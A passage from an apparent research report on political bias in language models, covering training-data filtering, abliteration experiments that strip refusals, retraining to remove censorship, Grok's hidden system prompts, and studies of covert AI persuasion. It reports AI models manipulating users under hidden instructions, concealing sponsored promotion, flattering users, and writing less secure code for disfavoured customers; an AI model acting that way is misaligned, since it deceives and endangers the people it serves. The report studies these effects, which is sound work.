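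The stages are also hard to separate. During post-training, developers often use a reward model, usually built from a base model, to score the assistant's attempts so that people don't have to rate every one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama rewarded different values than those built on Gemma did. Differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of data. A company can therefore carry a bias from pretraining into post-training without anyone choosing to.

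Sample answers seem to matter most in post-training. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 through post-training and found that training on sample answers generally set the values a model expressed, and that later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changed them. This fits the table of training text above, where OLMo's sample answers have the most one-sided political content of any collection.

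The differences between commercial models suggest that later training also contributes to the bias. In the Washington Post's test, for example, GPT-5.5 was far more one-sided than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google and OpenAI both rely heavily on web text, and the open collections suggest that such text leans the same way wherever a developer gets it. If the source text determined the final answers, the two models should have behaved more alike. Most likely, web text gives most models a mild lean to the left, and each company's later training then strengthens or reduces it. The companies haven't published enough to confirm this.

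### What filtering removes

Developers filter text before pretraining, which could affect a model's views even if nobody intended it to. The best-known evidence comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021), which examined C4, an open collection whose creators had dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list came from a project to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine.

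Dodge and colleagues sampled the dropped pages and found that only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed, including some about same-sex marriage. The researchers estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

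The 42% figure depends on a program, trained on tweets, that sorted pages by dialect. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of African American English check pages that the program had assigned to that dialect. Fewer than half had clear features of it, and many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The direction of the effect still seems right, because the word list reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect that the researchers measured.

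Newer collections have the same problem. Deas and colleagues looked for African American English in 12 of them. The share of documents containing it ranged from 0.0009%, in a collection that keeps only highly educational text, to 0.18%, in one with little filtering. In one general collection it was 0.007%. They also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than in African American English.

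The effect on women depends on the type of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Three filters that detect toxic language removed less than 1% of the mentions of every group, though usually a larger share for women than for men. Quality filters removed 11% to 45%, and more mentions of men than of women.

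These filters did little to create the imbalance between mentions of men and women. The unfiltered pages already mentioned men more than three times as often as women, and the most aggressive quality filter slightly reduced the imbalance. The count relies on Wikipedia and related sources to identify people, and these cover men better. Quality filters are also a poor way to remove harmful text, since they kept between 69% and about 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged.

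The makers of a quality filter have to decide what counts as good writing, and they often train the filter to favor pages that resemble Wikipedia or another trusted source. *AboutMe* (2024) used website authors' self-descriptions to show that filters score sites differently depending on the author's social role and location. It also describes an earlier test with high school newspapers, in which GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to accept writing from wealthier, more educated and urban areas, which could happen without anyone being prejudiced against poor or rural students.

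Developers have good reasons to filter anyway. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) trained models on text with different amounts of filtering. Quality filters improved performance on nearly all tasks, even though they left less training text. Toxicity filters made models less likely to produce toxic language, but also worse at recognising it. A model used to find abusive comments might therefore work better if its training data included some abusive text.

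None of these studies measured whether filtering moves a model's political answers to the left or right. Ceron and colleagues provide weak evidence against the idea that filtering creates the left lean. Of the four pretraining collections they compared, the two they describe as least curated, The Pile and RefinedWeb, have the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. But the collections also differ in their sources, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

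### What remains untested in commercial models

There is good evidence that state-controlled media in mainstream training data distorts a model's answers. Researchers have found this material in an open dataset, shown that it can change a small model's answers, and found signs of the same effect in commercial models. The evidence is weaker for left-leaning American politics. The training text and the answers lean the same way, but no experiment has shown that one causes the other.

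Common filters clearly remove some people's writing more than others', at least in open collections, but it is unknown whether this makes commercial models politically biased. This is partly because outsiders don't know which filters the companies use. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of filtering harmful text in those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. In its Gemini report, Google said only that it had filtered according to its own policies.

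A direct way to test whether filtering causes bias would be to train the same model twice, once on filtered text and once on unfiltered text, give both copies the same post-training, and ask them the same political questions. A company could do this with its own data and filters. Outside researchers could run a smaller test with OLMo 3, since its training text is public, but they would still have to guess how the text and filters used for GPT or Claude differ.

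## Does removing refusals remove bias?

Outsiders can't retrain GPT or Claude to find the source of a bias, but they can download an open-weight model and an abliterated copy of it and ask both the same questions. Abliteration doesn't train the model on new text, so if the answers differ, the edit is the likely cause. Ko ran this comparison on two models, with questions about Taiwan's status and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The edit barely changed one model's political answers. It changed the other's considerably and ended its refusals about 1989, but the edited model still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China.

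### Telling a change of stance from a readiness to agree

Removing refusals can make a model more likely to say yes to any question, and a single question can't distinguish this from a change of stance. In a pilot test, an abliterated copy of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American chip company NVIDIA, switched to yes when Ko asked in Chinese whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Ko mistakenly took this as a sign that refusal training had been hiding a pro-Beijing view. The main experiment pointed instead to a general shift towards yes. The original model had been close to undecided on the question, and the edit raised its probability of answering yes from 0.42 to 0.60. The edit also raised the probability of a yes to "Is Taiwan a country?", from 0.22 to 0.51.

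For the main experiment, Ko used pairs of opposing statements. One pair sets "Taiwan has a president directly elected by its people" against "Taiwan has no president, only a regional leader". The model may answer only yes or no, and the score for the pair is the average probability of a yes to Taiwan's side minus the average probability of a yes to Beijing's side. Index S is the mean of these scores over all the pairs:

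S = mean of [P(yes to Taiwan's side) − P(yes to Beijing's side)]

A model that always agrees with Taiwan's side and never with Beijing's scores +1. A model that does the reverse scores −1, and one that doesn't distinguish between the two sides scores 0.

Suppose a model answers yes to Taiwan's statements with probability 0.6 and to Beijing's with probability 0.2, so its index is 0.4. If an edit makes the model more agreeable and raises both probabilities by 0.1, the index is still 0.4. A tester who asked only about Beijing's statements would see support for Beijing grow by half, from 0.2 to 0.3.

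Ko used 16 pairs about Taiwan's status, three about 1989, and three control pairs on matters such as whether South Korea belongs to North Korea. Each pair appeared in English and in both kinds of Chinese characters: Traditional, which people use in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, and Simplified, which people use in the People's Republic, Singapore and Malaysia. A program converted the characters without changing the words. The second model was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. These are the scores on the 16 pairs about Taiwan:

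| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, abliterated, with a system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

### What the edit changed in each model

Bolt's scores moved by at most 0.06. Across the Taiwan and Tiananmen pairs together, its probability of saying yes rose by about 0.1 for Taiwan's statements and 0.04 for Beijing's, so most of the change came from agreeing more with both sides.

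Bolt is a weak test of what abliteration can do, though. The original refused only once in 243 longer answers, so there was almost nothing to remove, and the edit took only partial effect in some layers. When Ko asked in Chinese whether the model supported Taiwan independence, the original and the edited copy each replied four times out of six with a single sentence saying that NVIDIA researchers had trained it. This reply avoids the question as effectively as a refusal, but it seems to be a separate behavior that the edit doesn't affect.

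Qwen's scores rose by between 0.21 and 0.34. (Ko calculated the changes before rounding the scores.) The change was larger on questions about 1989. The original model refused to answer 23 times out of 27, and its other four answers gave the official account without details. On the yes-or-no questions in Traditional Chinese, it agreed about equally often with the statement that the army had fired on civilians and the statement that the army had not. The abliterated copy refused none of the 27 and clearly separated the true statement from the false one in all three scripts. This result supports the case for uncensored models, because the facts were already in the weights and removing the refusals made them available.

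The abliterated Qwen still used official Chinese vocabulary. In one answer, it told the user that people usually call the events "the June Fourth incident or the 1989 turmoil", and the second name derives from Beijing's own term. In Simplified Chinese, the model was more likely than not to agree that the events of 1989 were a peaceful pro-democracy movement, and also more likely than not to agree that they were a counter-revolutionary riot.

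The abliterated Qwen still answered yes to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. It did use less of the scripted language, calling Taiwan an inalienable or integral part of China in 115 longer answers, compared with 166 of 243 for the original model.

The results may differ because Alibaba trained the model to handle Tiananmen and Taiwan differently. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* describes a smaller Qwen model that refuses questions about Tiananmen but produces propaganda about Taiwan, Xinjiang and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. Abliteration targets refusals, so it helps most with Tiananmen and leaves most of the slant on Taiwan in place.

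These results come from only two pairs of models, both compressed to about two bits per weight to fit on a home computer. The person who built the abliterated Qwen stored many of the edited parts at higher precision than in the original, which might account for some of its improvement. The statements on Taiwan's side follow the constitution of the Republic of China, which Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, openly prefers as the standard. A reader who rejects that standard can still compare each model with its edited copy, because both were tested on the same statements.

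### Characters and instructions matter more than the edit

Switching from Traditional to Simplified characters changed the original Bolt's score by 0.53, about nine times as much as abliteration did. The original model's probability of answering yes when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional. Bolt is an American model, and NVIDIA says it tested for unwanted bias only in English.

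A likely explanation for the difference between scripts is that the characters indicate where a text comes from. The model isn't simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese, since every model scored at least +0.92 in every script on the control pairs about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Ko sampled 740,000 Chinese documents from an open collection of web text and found Beijing's political vocabulary in 14.5% of the Simplified documents that mention Taiwan, compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. The collection isn't the training text of either model, but the finding fits the earlier evidence that state-controlled text shapes answers in the language where it is common. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) also gives examples of ChatGPT answering differently in the two scripts, including on the simple request "Tell me about the Uyghur people".

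The name used for the state also affected the scores. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the People's Republic in full, every model's average score rose by 0.10 to 0.33. One reason may be that Beijing's writers constantly claim Taiwan but seldom mention the Republic of China as still existing, so the models have no stock phrase to repeat.

A four-sentence system prompt had the largest effect. It told the abliterated Qwen that its user was in Taiwan, that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state, that the model may explain Beijing's claims but not state them as fact, and which language to use. The scores rose to at least +0.93 in all three scripts. The scores on 1989 also rose, to between +0.82 and +0.90, although the prompt didn't mention 1989.

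This remedy is easy to apply, but it works partly because the prompt gives the model the answers it is then tested on. Ko expects a prompt asserting the opposite would work as well. The remedy also helps only people who already know about the bias and have a view of what the answer should be. Someone who installs an uncensored model to learn about an unfamiliar dispute can't write that prompt. Ko also didn't try the prompt on the original Qwen, so the experiment doesn't show whether the refusals have to be removed first.

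Ko also found that anyone who holds a model's weights can bias it directly. When Ko added a learned push towards Taiwan's side to the edited Bolt's internal activity, its scores on new statements rose by 0.04 to 0.06. Reversing the push lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11.

### Would the left lean survive?

Venice promises AI without ideological bias, mainly as an alternative to Western models with a liberal slant. Ko tested only Chinese politics, so the study provides indirect evidence about this promise.

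The lean may well remain after refusals are removed, because in the Washington Post's test it appeared in answers that the models already gave. It appeared even in Gab's self-described conservative model, Arya. Removing refusals could also make a model look more partisan without changing its lean. Some models avoid political questions by responding that they have no opinions, and if the edit makes this response less common, users would see more of whatever lean the model already has.

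Researchers could test this directly by giving matched requests and plain policy questions to an open-weight American model and its abliterated copy. They would need pairs of opposing statements, as in Ko's study, or they might again mistake a readiness to agree for a political shift.

### Changes on a task with nothing to refuse

If abliteration removed only refusals, it would have no effect on a task that never causes a refusal. Fafuła tested this with stock-market bets, comparing Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, neither of which ever refused to bet, with an abliterated copy of each. Each model played the research director of a simulated investment fund, read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate about a company, and bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. The bets covered 60 Warsaw companies over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each bet, for a total of 5,400 decisions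 per model and 21,600 overall.

The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Warsaw's main index rose by 15.4% over the period, but that can't explain the difference because the original and abliterated models read identical evidence. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen). The more optimistic models showed no added skill, and none of the four models did better than simply holding the shares.

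Each decision had to include one sentence admitting what might be wrong with it. The abliterated models made these sentences longer, but words such as "risk" and "uncertain" fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. Concessions such as "although" became more common. Someone using the explanation to judge how far to trust the advice would see less doubt in it. Yet when Fafuła repeated a decision, the abliterated models changed their bets about as rarely as the originals.

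After abliteration, the models' average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Although Gemma's average hardly changed, the share of its bets with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. If abliteration only removed limits on what the models would say, both should have become more confident. Users therefore can't predict how it will change one model's confidence from its effect on another.

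The finding about optimism is the strongest, because Fafuła predicted it in writing before running the main test. Another prediction, about very low confidence, failed, and Fafuła settled the list of doubt words only after the run. One publisher, huihui-ai, made both edited copies, and the models did only one kind of task, in Polish. Fafuła also notes that the models may have become more positive in general, not just about shares, which would fit Bolt's greater readiness to say yes.

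Fafuła's pilot also suggests caution about Ko's result for Qwen. The pilot's original and abliterated models were compressed differently, and the abliterated one appeared to have lost its low-confidence answers. With uncompressed models, that finding reversed for Gemma. Later, an outdated formatting file in the abliterated Gemma garbled its instructions, and Fafuła had to discard and re-collect 5,400 decisions. Most people who download a community model will never notice faults like these, and they may attribute the results to the removal of refusals.

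### The cost to accuracy

A popular abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-27B, also from huihui-ai, scored 83.8% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to medicine. The original model scored 84.4%, and the difference is small enough to be noise. This result doesn't support Venice's claim that restrictions make AI less intelligent, which implies that removing them should improve a model's answers.

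It lost more on TruthfulQA, where the popular answer to each question is false. One question is whether juice fasts detoxify the body, and many people believe they do, without scientific evidence. The share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer highest fell from 40.3% to 34.5%. A second score, which counts the probability the model gives to all the true answers, fell from 58.3% to 51.4%. Arditi and colleagues, whose discovery made abliteration possible, had noticed a similar weakness on this test.

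The six-point drop means that the edited model repeated common misconceptions more often. It may have become more likely to agree with familiar claims, or the questions may be close to subjects that the original model treated with caution. The result covers only one edited copy of one model, though people had downloaded that copy about 216,000 times. Its maker, huihui-ai, calls the editing method crude, so a more careful edit might lower the score less.

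The stock-market test found little loss of basic competence. All four models gave every answer in the required format. The abliterated Gemma was somewhat vaguer about what would change its decision, naming a specific price or level in 85% of decisions compared with 95% for the original. The two Qwen versions were equally precise, but their attitudes to the bets differed considerably, which a standard exam would miss.

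### Retraining a model to change its answers

Unlike abliteration, retraining can teach a model new answers. The best-known example is R1 1776, which the search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity's staff listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, gathered some 40,000 user questions about them in several languages, and retrained DeepSeek-R1 on answers they considered factual. Perplexity reported that the new model answered the censored questions and did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

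This changed R1's slanted answers as well as its refusals. R1 1776 discussed Taiwan instead of reciting official prose about it, as R1 had. But the list covered only subjects that Beijing censors, so the project didn't address any bias R1 had on American abortion law or European migration. Perplexity also decided which answers were factual. That is easy to defend for the shootings of 1989, but harder for Taiwan's proper status, where part of the disagreement is about principles.

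Companies now offer similar treatment for newer models. Hirundo, which evaluates and modifies open-weight models for businesses, uses extra training to make a model forget a behaviour while keeping its other abilities. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that 89.8% of one Qwen3.6 model's answers to Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions were censored or followed the Communist Party's line, and that this share fell to 2.8% after treatment.

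The anoni.net community describes a second case in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Interpretic AI edited Qwen3.8-27B and tested it on Pan and Xu's questions. The original model censored 98 of the 113 sensitive questions, and the edited version censored 4. Interpretic tested these questions only in Chinese, used an unnamed language model as the judge, and published neither a paper nor the code for its edit. Interpretic also warns that a full answer isn't necessarily correct.

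These reductions are much larger than Ko's, but the methods and measures differ. Hirundo counts refusals and party-line answers together, so its total doesn't show how much each fell. Both companies were also testing their own products, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November 2026. Still, a drop from 90% to 3% suggests that treatment aimed at political answers can remove much more of the slant than removing refusals in general.

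Hirundo also looked for bias in a task where the model does what the user asks. It had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer named in the system prompt, and then attacked the programs. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. The model did not refuse the task, so there was no refusal to remove, and a customer would see only a working program.

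After Hirundo's treatment, these gaps were no longer statistically significant. Luria goes a little far in concluding that the weakness lies in the weights and that removing the party's influence removes it. The experiment used a single programming task, which Hirundo chose from 11 because it showed the clearest gap, and one other comparison still showed a gap for the American contractor after the treatment. Hirundo accepts that it can't tell whether anyone planted the difference. It compared the treated model with Alibaba's original, not with an abliterated copy, so the test can't show what removing refusals alone would have done.

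Bias can also pass into products whose makers never intended it. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, tested small models that decide which requests a larger AI system may handle. Perplexity's model, which is built on Qwen, rated requests about China 16 points higher on a 100-point restriction scale than matched requests about other places. OpenAI's equivalent showed almost no difference. Perplexity had retrained R1 to answer questions about China, but according to Hirundo's measurements, it later distributed a filter that was biased against them. Such a filter could block a user's request even if the chat model behind it were uncensored. Hirundo's patch reduced the bias by 46% to 82% across 17 of these decision models.

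### Whose judgement replaces the old one?

Each of these companies needed a definition of a biased answer before it could remove bias. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) explicitly defines an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". By this standard the Chinese models vary, and one from the GLM family answered a question about human rights violations in China with a plain yes. A model that scores well has moved towards a Western liberal view rather than become neutral.

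Automatic scoring adds its own mistakes. Ko scored the models' longer answers using the rules of two related Taiwanese tests, one of them Ko's own, that fail answers for containing certain phrases. Of the original Bolt's 89 failed answers, 64 didn't assert Beijing's position. Many reported it as Beijing's claim, and some failed for stating that Taiwan is *not* part of the People's Republic, because that sentence contains a forbidden phrase. A company that retrained a model to pass such a test might teach it to avoid mentioning Beijing's position, which would be a new kind of censorship.

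Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) is more open about replacing one set of values with another. Nous, an American developer of open models, retrained Qwen3.8-27B to "reinforce Western values" and measured the change with 803 prompts across seven categories of values. Nous worries that the leading AI companies share a very similar worldview, and that systems built on their models could therefore all go wrong in the same way.

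Arete is close to what Hartford asked for, a model for people who hold particular values. It does not support the claim that uncensored models are neutral, because Nous chose the values and named them in the title. Those values are also less settled than the word "Western" suggests, since the Swedish and American tests of political bias placed the political centre in quite different places. But Nous published its training examples along with the weights, so users who distrust its judgement can read what it taught the model. Interpretic's users have only the company's description of a "targeted weight edit".

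## Does running an uncensored model reduce manipulation?

Running a model at home prevents some kinds of manipulation, because the company that made the model can no longer change it, give it hidden instructions or sell space in its answers. Removing the model's refusals adds little to this protection. An ordinary open-weight model provides nearly all of it, and the user doesn't have to trust the stranger who made an uncensored copy.

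### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which openly gives people facts and reasons and lets them judge. A manipulator might instead misrepresent the facts or exploit a common mental bias.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. If the chatbot says it will argue against the idea and then gives accurate reasons, it is persuading the user but not manipulating them, even if the argument changes their mind. Giving the same reasons is manipulative if the company has secretly instructed the model to oppose the policy and the user thinks the answer is impartial. A hidden advertisement is manipulative for the same reason, because the user mistakes a paid recommendation for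 impartial advice.

Flattery is harder to classify. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 study, found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to resolve it, yet trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The flattering answers also mentioned the other person less often. Nobody concealed the flattery, and it may be an accident of training, since the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. Flattery is much closer to manipulation if a company notices that it keeps users talking and leaves it in for that reason.

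It is also hard to tell from a conversation how much it influenced someone. Akbulut and colleagues gave a Gemini model a hidden goal in experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They told one version to use specific manipulative techniques and another not to deceive anyone. The model changed some people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how many people it influenced.

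### What local use prevents

Switching from a commercial chatbot to an uncensored model on a home computer changes both who controls the model and whether it refuses requests. Switching to an ordinary open-weight model on the same computer changes only who controls it, so the table includes that option for comparison.

| Channel | Hosted commercial model | Unmodified model at home | Uncensored model at home |
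|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after release | Possible at any time, without notice | None unless the user installs a new version | None unless the user installs a new version |
| Hidden system prompt | Usual | User can read and replace it | User can read and replace it |
| Advertising | Company can build it into answers | No company can add it later | No company can add it later |
| Logging and profiling | Company can keep records across conversations | None by the developer if the software works offline | None by the developer if the software works offline |
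| Bias in the weights | Present | Present | Mostly still present |
| Flattery | Present, and the company can adjust it | Present | Present, perhaps stronger |
| Tampering with the copy | User relies on the company | User relies on the original developer | User relies on the developer and whoever altered the copy |

The two home models offer the same protection on the first four channels. That protection depends on the software around the model as well as the weights, because an app can add its own instructions or send conversations elsewhere. A home model that searches the web can also pick up advertising and propaganda from the pages it reads.

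The protection disappears if the user reaches an uncensored model through a company's website, as Venice's customers do.

### Grok in 2025

xAI's Grok is the clearest example of a company steering a model after release. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes how users asked Grok in February 2025 who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. When they looked at its reasoning, they found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company had reversed the change.

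During the "white genocide" episode in May, the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a dog show photo and asked, "is this true?" Grok replied about violence against white farmers. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), xAI took nearly two days to explain that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that broke company policy. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

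After Grok praised Hitler in July, xAI mainly blamed instructions other than the "politically incorrect" one. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that an update had mistakenly restored some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. xAI said this had made Grok repeat the extremism in users' posts instead of refusing or answering responsibly.

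The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using the system prompts xAI had given it over time. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025). A business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts probably caused much of the slant.

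Some changes to Grok followed Musk's complaints. WUSF (2025) reports that Grok once gave "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his frequent concerns.

Outsiders can't check whether individual employees were to blame in February and May, but either way, users received slanted answers without knowing about the instructions behind them. Publishing the prompts helps researchers more than ordinary users, few of whom will look for them. The prompts also don't show everything that shapes Grok's answers. The Decoder points out that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training, and that Grok 4's reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts on subjects such as immigration and abortion.

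Grok also refuses less than many of its competitors. In the Oversight Board's test, Grok 4 Fast wrote every critical flyer and limerick, so a company can steer a model's answers even when the model refuses very little. Someone running a fixed copy of a model at home, with their own system prompt, would have avoided all of these changes, whether or not the copy refused requests.

### How far hidden steering moves people

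In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, talk to GPT-3.5. Each person's version had a hidden liberal instruction, a hidden conservative one or neither. In one task, people learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover funds between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

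The hidden instructions influenced people in both parties. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. People who noticed the bias were no less susceptible to it, though those who knew more about AI seemed slightly less influenced.

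On two obscure policies that liberals usually support, even the neutral version moved people to the left, and the liberal instruction had no further effect. A model may therefore influence opinions without any hidden instruction, although people might have liked the policies more once they understood them. The study used an old model and measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so the effects would probably be smaller in everyday life.

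The best evidence on everyday use is much more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant and recruited registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

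Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden instruction by about 1, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

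The hidden instruction had little effect mainly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's app, but by the end 40% had still seen no mention of it. In an earlier test, they paid participants to discuss social media, and a hidden instruction to praise it moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations. More than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

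These results suggest that secretly persuading many people on a chosen subject is difficult. They are less reassuring about subjects that users raise themselves. When someone asks a chatbot about the death penalty, it can slant its answer without having to change the subject. Velez and colleagues also tested only one policy, while a model's political lean can affect its answers on many.

Any conversation with a shopping chatbot can include hidden persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly marked one in five books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. That share rose to 26.8% with a chatbot that simply showed the sponsored books first, and to 61.2% with a chatbot that the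 researchers had told to promote them.

When the researchers warned people and labeled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop. When the researchers told the model to hide its intentions, it persuaded fewer people, but 40.7% still chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

The chatbots included DeepSeek and Qwen models as well as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were. An open-weight model will sell books for a shop about as well as a commercial one. Running the open-weight model at home helps because the shop no longer writes its instructions.

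### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments suggest that persuasion depends mostly on how much information a model gives. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They measured how much people agreed with a political statement before and after the conversation, and compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

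Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Moral appeals did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. What a company knows about its users may therefore matter less for political persuasion than many people fear, though there are other reasons to object to a company keeping users' conversations.

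The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling another model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that makes many claims gives the user more to check, and most people can't check two dozen during a chat.

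Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the user's mind most, then sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. The Llama model is small enough to run on a home computer, so someone who alters and shares a model could make it highly persuasive without a large company's resources.

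A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the explanation about quantity. It compared models with people, including four world debating champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The models' advantage doesn't depend on whether they refuse dangerous requests.

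The closest thing to a direct comparison of censored and uncensored models is a study of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. People rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after a model argued for or against it.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
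|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Removing the safeguards made little difference. The standard model argued for the theories just as readily, and the 1.7-point gap between the two models was not statistically significant. Of the checkable claims, 26.5% were false without safeguards and 22.8% with them. An instruction to be accurate helped much more than the safeguards did, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to support.

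However, when Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2, a newer model, to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory or refused, and people's belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the instruction and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

Refusals can therefore protect users from the business that writes a model's instructions. Removing the refusals from a model like GPT-5.2 might also remove its resistance to deceiving users, though the study did not test this. That loss matters less to people who run a model at home, because they write their own instructions. It could matter a great deal to customers of a business that builds its chatbot on an uncensored model, since they can't see what the business has told it to do.

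In all these comparisons, the models were told to persuade, so the results can't show whether an uncensored model would mislead people more or less often without that instruction. They do suggest that users would have trouble judging this themselves, because people rated both the standard and altered GPT-4o models as more informative when they promoted a conspiracy theory than when they argued against one. However, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its original level.

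### Flattery and tailored answers

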